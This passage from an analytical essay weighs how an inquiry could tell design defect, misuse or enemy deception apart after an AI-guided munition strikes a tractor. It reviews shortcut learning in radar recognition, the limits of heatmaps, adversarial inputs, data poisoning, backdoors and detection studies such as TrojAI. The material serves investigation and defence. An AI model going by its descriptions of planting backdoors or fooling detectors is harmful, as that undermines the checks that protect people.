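For a small network called A-ConvNet, the values were 5.80 for clutter, 7.19 for the vehicle and 3.16 for the shadow, so clutter accounted for 36 per cent of the total. Across the eight networks, clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. It was highest in the network with the best test accuracy, where the vehicle contributed only 27 per cent.

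Grass should not reveal what is parked on it. In MSTAR it does, partly because the contrast between vehicle and ground differs from one vehicle type to another and follows the same pattern in the training and test images. Li and colleagues measured the contrast in decibels:

contrast = 20 × log₁₀(average brightness of vehicle / average brightness of clutter)

To test whether this was the shortcut, they gave each image a new contrast, drawn at random from a narrow range such as 11 to 14 decibels, by brightening or dimming the ground clutter. For example, if an image with a contrast of 17 decibels was assigned 12, its clutter was multiplied by 10^(5/20), or about 1.8. Clutter then accounted for a smaller share of the networks' decisions, which confirms that the contrast was part of the shortcut. The larger networks still relied on the ground, because this adjustment changes its brightness but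 not its texture.

Like other attributions, the shares depend on the baseline, which here is faint random noise. So "50 per cent" does not mean that half of the network's correct answers came from the grass.

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, took a more direct approach. They blacked out regions of the MSTAR test images and counted how many vehicles a trained network still recognised. The percentages below cover all ten types and three of the individual ones:

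| Regions left visible | All ten types | BTR-70 troop carrier | ZIL truck | ZSU anti-aircraft gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 98 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| Shadow and clutter | 27 | 29 | 97 | 4 |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65 | 98 | 74 | 72 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33 | 5 | 34 | 99 |
| Vehicle only | 34 | 6 | 36 | 99 |
| Shadow only | 16 | 2 | 48 | 4 |
| Clutter only | 23 | 70 | 97 | 4 |

The same network recognised the anti-aircraft gun from the vehicle alone and the troop carrier mostly from the ground. An investigator who had shown that the network used a shortcut for one type of vehicle could not assume that it used the same shortcut for another.

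The truck's 97 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may default to "ZIL" when it is uncertain, which would produce a high score for trucks on almost any damaged image. They also point out that some use of the ground may be legitimate, since radar echoes that bounce between a vehicle and the ground carry information about the vehicle's height. Blacking out a shadow that is already dark barely changes the image, so it is a weak test of the shadow's influence.

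A newer experiment avoids one of these problems by training the network on the altered images as well as testing it on them. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. A network trained on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. Another network, trained on the vehicle with most of the ground removed, reached 98.5 per cent.

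That 98.5 per cent is far from the 34 per cent in Belloni and colleagues' table. Their network had never trained on vehicles surrounded by black, so the unfamiliar images probably caused part of its failure. Shaya's networks had trained on such images, but their results show what a network could learn from the ground, not how much a network trained on whole images uses it. The case for a shortcut in MSTAR is strong because experiments with different weaknesses all support it, whereas a single heatmap of the tractor has no such support.

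### When a shortcut is a defect

A design defect is a legal conclusion about the people who built the network, so the family would have to show more than that the network learned a shortcut. They would have to show that the developer could have discovered the shortcut, that it contributed to this strike, and that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk.

It would be easy to prove that a company training a radar recogniser on MSTAR today could have discovered the defect. Shaya traces the warnings back to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting ground that the training and test images had in common. Shaya's own checks, one with only the background visible and one with only the vehicle, take two extra training runs. A good test score would not excuse a developer who skipped them, because the score doesn't reveal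 the problem. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and Shaya's ordinary network both had 99.1 per cent accuracy on MSTAR, but with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent and the ordinary network 73.3.

The MSTAR papers, like the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them, would have shown the munition's developer that networks learn backgrounds. But those papers used radar images and the developer used camera pictures, so it would not have learned about mud in particular from them. The inquiry should ask whether anyone at the company tested the network's reliance on backgrounds before delivery and what the result was.

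Causation is harder to establish. Li and colleagues measured what raised the score for the correct vehicle type, not what produced mistakes. Shaya comes closer with a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. A network trained on sandstone and bare soil recognised 96.8 per cent of vehicles in those surroundings but only 22.8 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicles alone, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore contributed to the errors, but removing it lowered the error rate only from 77.2 to 69.2 per cent, a net reduction of about a tenth. Most of the mistakes in unfamiliar scenes had some other cause, even though the network had been shown to use a shortcut.

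Reliance on a shortcut can also vary between images, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) studies this variation within fixed, trained models. For the tractor, that one frame gives fairly good evidence that the vehicle and the background both contributed to the dive, since hiding either would have prevented it. But the family claims that the munition would not have attacked the same tractor on grass, and a black rectangle over the background is a poor substitute for a grass field.

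The alternative design is where published experiments help most. Li and colleagues' re-weighting is an obvious candidate, but they used it to test why networks rely on clutter, so a claimant would still have to measure its effect on mistaken identifications. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, compared designs on accuracy. They tested A-ConvNet on whole images and on images from which a standard thresholding procedure had removed the ground and the shadow. They also built a new network, HDANet, that learns to suppress the ground internally. The figures are percentages of vehicles recognised:

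| Design | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet, whole image | 98.1 | 69.1 |
| A-ConvNet, ground and shadow removed | 94.9 | 85.3 |
| HDANet | 99.6 | 94.8 |

Removing the ground costs A-ConvNet 3.2 points in familiar scenes and gains it 16.1 in new ones. If a fraction p of the munition's flights takes place over new terrain, the altered design is more accurate overall when

16.1 × p > 3.2 × (1 − p)

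which holds if p is more than about 0.17, or one flight in six. This is the kind of comparison that the risk-utility test asks for, though the figures are only a rough guide. The familiar test used ten vehicle types and the new-scene test only three, all on grassland.

The developer could reply that removing the shadow also removed the outline of a tank's gun barrel, and that A-ConvNet's accuracy on modified versions of the vehicles fell from 96.7 to 91.4 per cent. That would be a serious loss in a weapon meant to find guns. *IRASNet* (2024) likewise reports that performance declined significantly when its network was trained and tested on only the target and shadow. HDANet seems to avoid the trade-off, but it did not exist in 2020, so a company can't be blamed for leaving it out of a munition designed then. Simpler methods were available by that time, however, and Shaya reports that Heiligers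 and Huizing reached 97.2 per cent on MSTAR in 2018 using the vehicle alone.

### Faults that researchers planted on purpose

The explanations that revealed shortcuts in the wolf and radar images are successes that people chose to report. Planted faults are a fairer test, and in 2020 Adebayo and colleagues planted four. Two were in the training data and one was in the weights, and the developer would be responsible for all three. The fourth was an input unlike anything the network had trained on, which resembles use outside approved conditions. The study therefore comes close to directly testing whether heatmaps can distinguish a bad design from misuse.

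For the first fault, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in the training pictures onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then labelled 97 per cent of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them in training, so it had learned the shortcut. The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. They scored visual similarity on a scale where identical images get 1 and random ones get almost 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. Every method scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison that allowed for which parts of the background the method highlighted when the animal was absent. This was a good result for the heatmaps, although the researchers already knew that the network relied on the background.

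The second fault was careless labelling, in which 10 per cent of the training pictures were given the wrong label. The heatmaps of those pictures had a similarity of between 0.73 and 0.99 to heatmaps from a network trained on the right labels, so an investigator would have had little chance of seeing the difference. In a preliminary trial, ranking the training pictures by their influence looked more promising, since a person would have had to check about 11 per cent of the training set on average to find the mislabelled ones. If the munition's developer had labelled trailers as guns, an investigator would be more likely to find the error in the label files than in a heatmap.

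The third fault replaced the trained weights with random ones, as in the earlier sanity check. Guided Backpropagation failed again, along with several related methods.

The fourth fault matters most for misuse. Adebayo and colleagues ran pictures of clothing through networks trained on other things, including handwritten digits, birds and dogs, and compared the heatmaps with those from a network trained on clothing. With the digit network, the similarity was 0.70 for plain gradients, 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and as high as 0.92 for one variant of SmoothGrad. A heatmap from a network that had never trained on clothing could therefore look much like one from a network that had.

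The numbers behind the heatmaps were different. For plain gradients, the two networks' pixel rankings had a correlation of about 0.001. An expert could detect such a mismatch by comparing rankings, but only with a second network trained on the right data. The tractor inquiry would need a version of the munition's network trained for farmland, which the developer may not have built.

### What people do with the heatmaps

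Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw pictures, the classifier's labels and heatmaps from one of three methods. They rated whether the classifier was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

Testers gave a normal network median ratings of 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. The medians were 2, 2 and 3 for a network that had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as pugs by a road. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. They rejected networks trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because the classifier's output was visibly wrong. They also judged the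 network by its wrong output when its weights had been damaged or the dogs belonged to breeds outside the training set.

That cue doesn't help after the strike, because everyone already knows that the label "self-propelled gun" was wrong, and it would be equally wrong whether the cause was a design defect or misuse. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the labels because dogs are familiar, and might behave differently on a task they know less about. Examining radar images could be such a task for an analyst.

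In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also measured false alarms, using a hospital tag, stripes or a background blur planted in images. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted feature, both for networks that relied on the feature and for normal networks that did not. For hand X-rays with the tag, plain gradients scored 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. For dogs, the normal network scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag. A heatmap that highlighted the tag was thus almost no evidence that the network used it.

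Concept activation raised fewer false alarms. Among the 200 people in that study, those warned about a shortcut gave the faulty network a median rating of 2 with concept activation, 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. Without a warning, the median was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none, so the explanations made people slightly more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network.

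### Later tests of the same idea

Clark and colleagues have since repeated the false-alarm test with the kind of feature that made the horse case famous. They trained networks on three versions of a set of cat and dog pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help distinguish them. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version did markedly worse when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, so the shortcut clearly mattered.

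With five attribution methods, the heatmaps gave pixels under a watermark about twice the average importance, whether or not the network had learned to use it. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or noise during training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. An edge detector gave similar results.

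In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high values, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed equally well, but some methods now gave the watermark less importance than its surroundings. The researchers conclude that the methods respond mainly to whatever stands out in the picture, and that earlier successes should be re-examined. A steel drawbar shining in low sun would stand out at least as much as a watermark. The shortcut did raise the watermark's average importance slightly, so the heatmaps contain a little of the right information, but a small effect across thousands of pictures is of little use in a case about one tractor.

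On the other side, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an automated search for sounds that recur in a network's explanations. Its developers planted five misleading sounds, and the networks learned four of them as shortcuts. The search described three of the four clearly, but it described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts in networks that had not learned one.

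This result is better than the image studies would suggest, possibly because the method looks for patterns across many recordings instead of interpreting one explanation. Four shortcuts are too few for a reliable error rate, and the result may not carry over from audio to images. But it suggests that the developer or an examiner could collect explanations of the munition's network from thousands of frames, look for recurring patterns, and then test them. This would provide evidence about the design, but the cause of this particular strike would have to be established separately.

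### One map and three causes

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap could leave the cause open, because different causes can produce the same heatmap. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators initially give a design defect a probability of 0.4, misuse 0.4 and enemy deception 0.2. They then receive a heatmap that is bright mainly on the background. If the design defect is that the network learned mud as a shortcut, the probability of such a heatmap might be 0.8. Under misuse it might be 0.6, because unfamiliar terrain can also push a network's score in odd directions. Under deception it might be 0.5, because an enemy who had altered the scene around the tractor could produce the same effect.

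Bayes' rule gives the revised probability of each cause:

P(cause given map) = P(cause) × P(map given cause) / total of these products over all causes

| Cause | Before the map | Chance of such a map | Product | After the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Misuse | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Deception | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.66, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The heatmap raises the probability of a design defect from 0.40 to 0.48, which is still too low for a civil court that asks whether the claim is more likely true than not. The size of that increase depends on the ratio between the chances in the third column. The family can show that a defect would produce a background-heavy map and still gain very little, because misuse would often produce one too.

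The middle column may even overstate the heatmap's value as evidence. If Clark and colleagues are right that heatmaps mostly follow whatever stands out in the picture, the three chances should be nearly equal. With values of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75, the probability of a defect would rise only from 0.40 to 0.41.

A second heatmap from a different method is not independent evidence, because two methods applied to the same frame and network would often agree whatever the cause was. An expert who treated it as independent would multiply by the same chances again and mistakenly arrive at a 0.57 probability of a defect, just past the civil standard.

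Now suppose that the investigators instead obtain a flight log showing that the munition stayed inside its approved area and settings. Allowing for errors in the record, the probability of such a log might be 0.9 given a defect, 0.9 given deception and 0.05 given misuse. Without any heatmap, the log lowers the probability of misuse from 0.40 to about 0.04 and raises that of a defect to 0.64. This ordinary record distinguishes misuse from the other two explanations better than the heatmap does, because it would look very different if the army had misused the weapon.

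The calculation also assumes that the strike had only one cause, but the network may have learned a shortcut and the commander may also have ignored a restriction. The jury in the Tesla case divided the fault between the driver and the company, and an inquiry into the tractor strike might have to do the same.

### When misuse points back to the design

The developer's defence depends on the approved conditions, so the inquiry should find out how precisely they were defined. A condition such as "temperate terrain" would seem to include a ploughed field, while "grass and paved surfaces only" would exclude it. In the second case, the developer would have to explain why it sold the army a weapon that could not operate over most of the ground near the front line. If the contract specified farmland, as in one version of the case, flying there was not misuse.

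Shaya's work on the depression angle, the angle at which a radar looks down at the ground, illustrates how narrow approved conditions can be. Average accuracy was between 71 and 89 per cent on vehicles imaged at the training angles. With the same amount of training data each time, it was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. A crew that approached a target somewhat more steeply than usual could therefore leave the approved conditions without doing anything that felt reckless.

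Gaps in the training data can be worse than a general lack of it. In another of Shaya's experiments, networks were trained on images of vehicles at 15 degrees and tested on images at 60. When none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. When 30 types had such images and ten did not, accuracy on those ten fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network misclassified 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the other 30 types. It had apparently learned to associate that angle only with the types it had been trained on there. A munition trained on images of guns in mud but of tractors only on grass could similarly mistake a tractor in mud for a gun.

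Shaya warns that a gap between an image's angle and the training angles leads to a confident wrong answer rather than an "unknown". The experiment recorded labels, not scores, so it does not show how many of the errors would have scored below a threshold like 0.85. Either way, the proposed remedy is simple and does not require a better network. The collection angle is always available to the system, so it can compare that angle with the training images for each type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

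A remedy like this turns an accusation of misuse into a question about design. The developer could have programmed the munition to compare its position with a map of approved terrain and not to dive over ploughed land. If that check would have cost little and the developer left it out, the family can point to a reasonable alternative design that would have saved the driver regardless of what the network had learned about mud. The army might be responsible for the decision to fly there, and the developer for building a weapon without the check.

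Warnings also help distinguish a design defect from misuse. A restriction on page 212 of a manual is weaker protection than an alert on the launch screen, and weaker still if the training course used farmland as its example. The inquiry would need the manual, the course materials, the screen design and any log of alerts the crew dismissed. If the screen showed a clear alert and the commander overrode it, the case for misuse is much stronger.

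How often crews broke the restriction matters too. Suppose the developer received reports that a third of all flights took place over terrain it had not approved. At that rate, going by the radar figures for A-ConvNet, the whole-image design would recognise about 88 per cent of vehicles overall and the design without the ground about 92 per cent. More widespread misuse would be more foreseeable, and would make it harder for the developer to justify a network that worked best only where the manual said to use it.

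## Telling enemy deception or sabotage from an honest error

The developer and the army both have an interest in blaming the enemy for the strike on the tractor, because the enemy will never appear before the inquiry. But a successful deception can also show that the developer or the army skipped an obvious precaution. The inquiry has to establish whether anyone interfered with the munition and, if so, whether someone else should have prevented it.

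### Four kinds of interference

Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war such as camouflage and decoys. If the munition had hit an empty plywood gun, the army would have lost a munition, but nobody would have done anything wrong. An enemy unit that fixed a dummy barrel to a working farmer's trailer, however, would probably have breached its own duty to protect civilians under its control. The attacking commander might share the blame if patrols had been reporting dummy guns in the area for weeks, because launching without a second look could then breach the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

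An adversarial input is an object or signal that someone has altered on purpose so that a network misclassifies it. Unlike a decoy, which is meant to fool anybody, it exploits what the network has learned, and a person may notice nothing odd. If an enemy painted a tractor so that a network selected it as a target, an analyst might still see a tractor with some paint on it. The enemy would be to blame for endangering the driver, but an army that had cut the analyst from the process to save time would have removed the check most likely to catch the error. The developer might also be at fault if it had never tested the network on altered objects, since researchers have been publishing such attacks for more than a decade.

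Poisoning happens long before the flight, when someone adds pictures to the training set, or changes pictures or labels already in it, so that the network learns a false association. The culprit could be a company that sells training pictures, an employee, or an outsider who got into the developer's files. The developer might be negligent if it bought pictures from an unvetted source and kept no record of where each one came from.

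A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. It can result from poisoned training pictures, or a supplier or intruder with direct access to the network can insert it. The network behaves normally without the trigger, so it would pass the army's acceptance tests. Whoever planted the backdoor is the main wrongdoer, but the developer might also be at fault for building on a ready-made network of unknown origin, or the army for storing software updates where an intruder could replace them.

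Under Learned Hand's formula, the care owed depends partly on how likely sabotage seemed at the time. Sabotage of neural networks has been a public concern since at least 2019, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to have a dedicated team or certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems, and to check where their data and models came from. They also concede that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models that modern AI relies on.

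A developer can be careful without catching every saboteur. Recording a digital fingerprint of the weights at delivery and checking it before launch takes almost no effort, so skipping this step would be hard to defend. But inspecting two million training pictures by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 5,600 hours and would still miss any alteration too subtle to see.

### Why an honest error can look like an attack

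Small changes to an image can fool a network that nobody has sabotaged. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) examined a network that sorted photographs into ten classes, such as truck, cat and ship. It correctly classified about 96.7 per cent of the unaltered test pictures. When they shifted the pixel values by no more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, in directions chosen to cause errors, it misclassified every picture.

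An engineer might show that a slight change to the tractor frame lowers the score from 0.91 to below 0.85. That would be weak evidence of an attack, because an honestly trained network could be just as sensitive.

The test teams in the TrojAI report looked for clean networks that competing research groups had wrongly judged to contain a backdoor. In most rounds of the competition, at least half the groups misjudged between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean networks. Reese and colleagues suspected that some of these networks had picked up weaknesses from ordinary training data that resembled planted triggers, but did not confirm this for these networks. In some rounds, the misjudged networks had also received more training designed to resist adversarial inputs. A developer that took this precaution might therefore be more likely to wrongly suspect its supplier of sabotage.

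Reese and colleagues give an example of how a shortcut can help an enemy. A network trained on aerial pictures might learn that sites with football pitches are schools. If a military base has a pitch, the network may label the base a school. The base's commander might have built the pitch to deceive the network or to keep the soldiers fit, and the picture would look the same in either case.

The munition's network would give the tractor the same score, 0.91, whether the farmer had welded a steel pipe to the trailer to carry hay or an enemy soldier had done so to attract a strike. No explanation of that score could distinguish the two cases, because the difference lies in who fitted the pipe and why. Investigators would have to ask the farmer's neighbours, look for identical pipes on other vehicles, or find an order that mentions them.

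### Whether a network that is easy to fool is defective

Being easy to fool can be a defect even if, as the developer could argue, all image networks can be fooled. The developer's premise is roughly right. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that research has shown adversarial examples to be widespread among classifiers. But the risk-utility test compares a product with a reasonable alternative, which doesn't have to be perfect. Deception is also one of the most foreseeable conditions a weapon will meet, because people use weapons against opponents who are trying to defeat them.

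The family would still need to identify an alternative. In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) record which of a network's internal units are active on ordinary and on adversarial inputs, then adjust or switch off the units that seem responsible for the errors. Doing this in a single layer improved accuracy on adversarial inputs by about 55 per cent on average, without retraining. They tested image classifiers and malware detectors, so the figure may not hold for a munition. For a munition finished before 2025, the family would have to name an older defence.

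Protection against tricks can make a network worse at its ordinary work, so its value depends on how often the enemy uses them. Suppose the original network would strike 2 per cent of untouched tractors and 60 per cent of doctored ones, while a hardened version would strike 3 per cent and 15 per cent. If the enemy has doctored a fraction q of the tractors, the hardened version strikes fewer overall when

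0.45 × q > 0.01 × (1 − q)

which holds if q is more than about 0.022, or one tractor in 46. A full comparison would also count the guns that each version misses. If the enemy had never tried such a trick before the munition went into service, the developer could reasonably have put q close to zero. After a few months of reports from the front, it could not, and the inquiry should ask whether anyone passed those reports to the developer and whether it offered an update.

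The developer could still be liable even if the enemy was involved. Under the EU's product liability directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. The family would still have to show that the weakness made the munition defective.

Sabotage might also support a manufacturing-defect claim. Such claims rarely fit neural networks because every munition normally carries the same approved weights. But if an intruder at the factory loaded altered weights into one batch, those munitions would depart from the design, and a court applying strict liability could hold the manufacturer liable even if its security was reasonable.

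### Flagging altered pictures with heatmaps

Hu and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could flag adversarial inputs while a network was running. Each heatmap is an 18-by-18 grid comparing pairs of concepts, such as "wheels", "metallic" and "ears", rather than a saliency map. A cell is filled in if the network's internal representation of the picture is closer to the row's concept than to the column's. For a picture of a truck, the cell for "metallic" over "ears" should be filled in. To compare the network's representation with words, Hu and colleagues fitted a formula that converts it into the representation used by CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures with captions.

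For each class, they made one typical grid from clean pictures and another from adversarial ones. They compared a new picture's grid with both, using

overlap = cells filled in both grids / cells filled in either grid

and flagged the picture if it overlapped more with the adversarial grid. Suppose the tractor's grid and the adversarial grid have 90 filled cells in common out of 200 filled in either, while the figures for the clean grid are 80 out of 210. The overlaps are 0.45 and 0.38, so the method would flag the frame.

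The results below are percentages. The names in the first column are those of published attack methods.

| Attack | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limiting the change to each pixel | 67.8 | 20.8 |
| FAB | 68.3 | 5.0 |
| FGSM | 74.0 | 5.7 |
| PGD, limiting the total change | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Random mixture | 63.1 | 15.3 |

The 9.7 per cent is less of a failure than it appears, because the network still classified 96.3 per cent of those pictures correctly, which left little to detect. The variation between classes is more worrying. Under the first attack, the method flagged 95 per cent of the altered pictures that the network labelled as cats, but also 55 per cent of the clean ones. For trucks, it flagged 52 per cent of the altered pictures and 10 per cent of the clean ones. An expert who quoted the average in a dispute about one type of vehicle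 could badly mislead a court.

In a separate test on unaltered pictures, the method caught 16.3 per cent of honest errors overall and wrongly flagged 4.9 per cent of correct classifications. In the same table, the detection rate is at least 50 per cent for every class, so the overall figure cannot be an average of the class figures. The test had only about 41 misclassified pictures, or roughly four per class, which is too few to establish the detection rate reliably.

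Hu and colleagues compared adversarial inputs with clean pictures, and honest errors with correct classifications. Neither test fits the inquiry's problem, because after the strike the inquiry already knows that the network was wrong and needs a method that separates adversarial inputs from honest errors. *DeepProv* has a similar limitation, since the consistent differences in internal activity that Ben Hmida and colleagues report are between adversarial and benign inputs, not between two kinds of error.

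Another of Hu and colleagues' experiments comes closer to telling attacks from honest errors. They divided the network into an encoder, which turns the picture into internal numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into class scores. They used CLIP to judge which part had caused each error. They attributed 93 per cent of the errors under the first attack to the encoder, but only 61 of 145 honest errors, or 42 per cent.

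These figures allow a rough calculation. If investigators had thought deception and an honest error equally likely, tracing the mistake to the encoder would raise the probability of deception to

0.93 / (0.93 + 0.42) = 0.69

and tracing it to the head would lower it to about 0.10. A head error would therefore be fairly good evidence against deception, while an encoder error would be only modest evidence for it. This assumes that the percentages carry over to the munition, which nobody has shown. They come from one network, and Hu and colleagues altered digital pictures, whereas an enemy would have had to alter a tractor in a field.

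### Searching a network for a backdoor

The TrojAI competition tested detection on a much larger scale. The organisers gave research groups trained networks, some clean and some with a planted backdoor, and asked them to estimate the probability that each network had been sabotaged. Over several years, the competition covered image classifiers, object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and cybersecurity tools.

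The groups settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's weights. It is fast and works best on small networks when there are known clean and sabotaged examples to compare. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would set off a backdoor. It needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two. It works less well if the trigger is large or varies between inputs.

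The scores are areas under the curve. Given one sabotaged network and one clean one, a method scoring 0.96 would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 96 per cent of the time. The best trigger inversion methods scored 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors, the kind of network in the munition. Across all rounds in the same table, individual groups' scores ranged from 0.61 to 1.00.

A high score does not mean that a flagged network has probably been sabotaged. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of sabotaged networks and 10 per cent of clean ones, and investigators initially put the chance of sabotage at 5 per cent. If the detector flags the munition's network, the chance rises to

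(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.006. The detector is more useful for clearing the supplier than for accusing it, provided that any backdoor resembles those on which the detector was tested.

That proviso matters because many detectors were fitted too closely to the networks in a particular round. Reese and colleagues also tried some of them on backdoors that worked less reliably than those in the competition. On question-answering models, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. On 12 sabotaged large language models, four detectors with perfect scores in the competition gave very uneven results, and the worst did little better than guessing.

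Even if a detector found a backdoor in the munition's network, the inquiry would have to show that it caused this strike. Trigger inversion can help by producing a candidate pattern to look for in the tractor frame. In one round on traffic signs, the test teams searched sabotaged networks for small patches that caused errors, then examined those that worked more than 80 per cent of the time. On the types of sign that the saboteur had targeted, these patches produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger in 73 per cent of cases, and most of the rediscovered patches looked similar to the originals. If the munition's backdoor responded to a yellow square and the frame contained nothing like one, the backdoor probably played no part in the driver's death, although the supplier would still have to explain its presence.

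The same experiment suggests a way to separate planted triggers from natural weaknesses. Apart from the rediscovered triggers, no small patch on a sign caused errors more than 80 per cent of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. A pattern that fools the munition's network in nearly every frame would therefore be more suspicious than one that fools it in half of them. The error rate would not be proof, since a saboteur might settle for a less reliable trigger.

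### Tracing an error to poisoned pictures

If investigators suspect poisoning, they can work backwards from the tractor frame to the training set. The influence function, which estimates the effect of leaving out a single picture, does this poorly, partly because poisoned pictures work as a group, so removing any one of them changes very little. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the function achieved less than 69 per cent precision and recall on a well-known attack. On a larger dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

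Shan and colleagues' method sorts the training pictures into clusters according to their effect on the network's weights. It then makes the network "unlearn" a cluster, using a shortcut that avoids full retraining, to test whether the error depends on it. It discards the clusters that don't contribute to the error and repeats the process until only the pictures that appear to have caused it remain. Across six types of attack, precision was over 98.4 per cent and recall over 96.8 per cent. At those rates, if a saboteur had planted 1,000 pictures, the method would find about 968 of them and wrongly flag about 16 harmless ones.

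The method needs the network, the complete training set and the exact input that caused the error. It can identify the pictures behind the error but not who was responsible for them. Shan and colleagues suggest combining it with records of where each picture came from, and warn that mistakes could lead to false accusations. Even if the method identified the right picture, those records would point to an honest supplier if an intruder had altered the file after delivery, unless the developer had kept a digital fingerprint of what it originally received. Finding a trailer labelled "self-propelled gun" also wouldn't show whether someone had mislabelled it deliberately or by mistake.

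Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, trace errors to organisations instead of pictures. In federated learning, several contributors train a shared network on their own data and send a central server only the changes they want to make to the weights. Allied armies might do this to avoid sharing secret pictures. The server saves some of these changes as training proceeds, and after an error it computes

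score of contributor i = −(sum over saved rounds of step size × ∇L · g_i)

where g_i is the contributor's change to the weights and ∇L is the gradient of the penalty for the misclassified frame when it carries the wrong label "gun". The score is high if the contributor's changes made the network more inclined to call the tractor a gun.

An honest army that contributed many pictures of guns would also score high, because its changes made the network more likely to answer "gun" in general. Jia and colleagues therefore compute a second score, using a random picture with the same label. The honest army scores high on both, but a saboteur scores high only on the frame that caused the error. In one test with 80 honest contributors and 20 malicious ones, using the first score alone led to ten false accusations, and using both led to none.

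In tests on 15 combinations of dataset and attack, the full method never wrongly accused more than 3.8 per cent of the honest contributors or missed more than 12.5 per cent of the malicious ones. Shan and colleagues' method, which was not designed for federated learning and had to be adapted, wrongly accused up to 37.5 per cent. Even 3.8 per cent of 80 honest contributors is about three innocent organisations, and an accusation of sabotage between allies would be serious. The full method was also less accurate against weak attacks. In another test, where the attack succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, it missed 35 per cent of the malicious contributors.

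Both methods assume that poisoning caused the error, which the tractor inquiry would need to establish. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a misclassification may instead come from low accuracy or an adversarial input, but leave a full study of how to recognise such cases to others. Jia and colleagues propose a preliminary check: if every suspicious group of contributors has about the same average score on the misclassified frame as on the random picture, they conclude that the frame was not the target of an attack. An inquiry should run a similar check, and measure its error rate on known honest mistakes, before looking for a saboteur.

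Screening the pictures before training may or may not have exposed the poison. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) reports erratic results for one screening method. In five runs on chest X-rays, the method found between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned pictures and raised no false alarms. In five runs on a set of everyday photographs, it found none of the poisoned pictures. In five runs on photographs without poison, it raised no alarms in three but wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 pictures in the other two. A developer who had skipped such a screen could argue, as a defence on causation, that it would probably have missed the poison anyway. The family could answer by running the screen on the developer's actual training set.

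### Backdoors that no test can find

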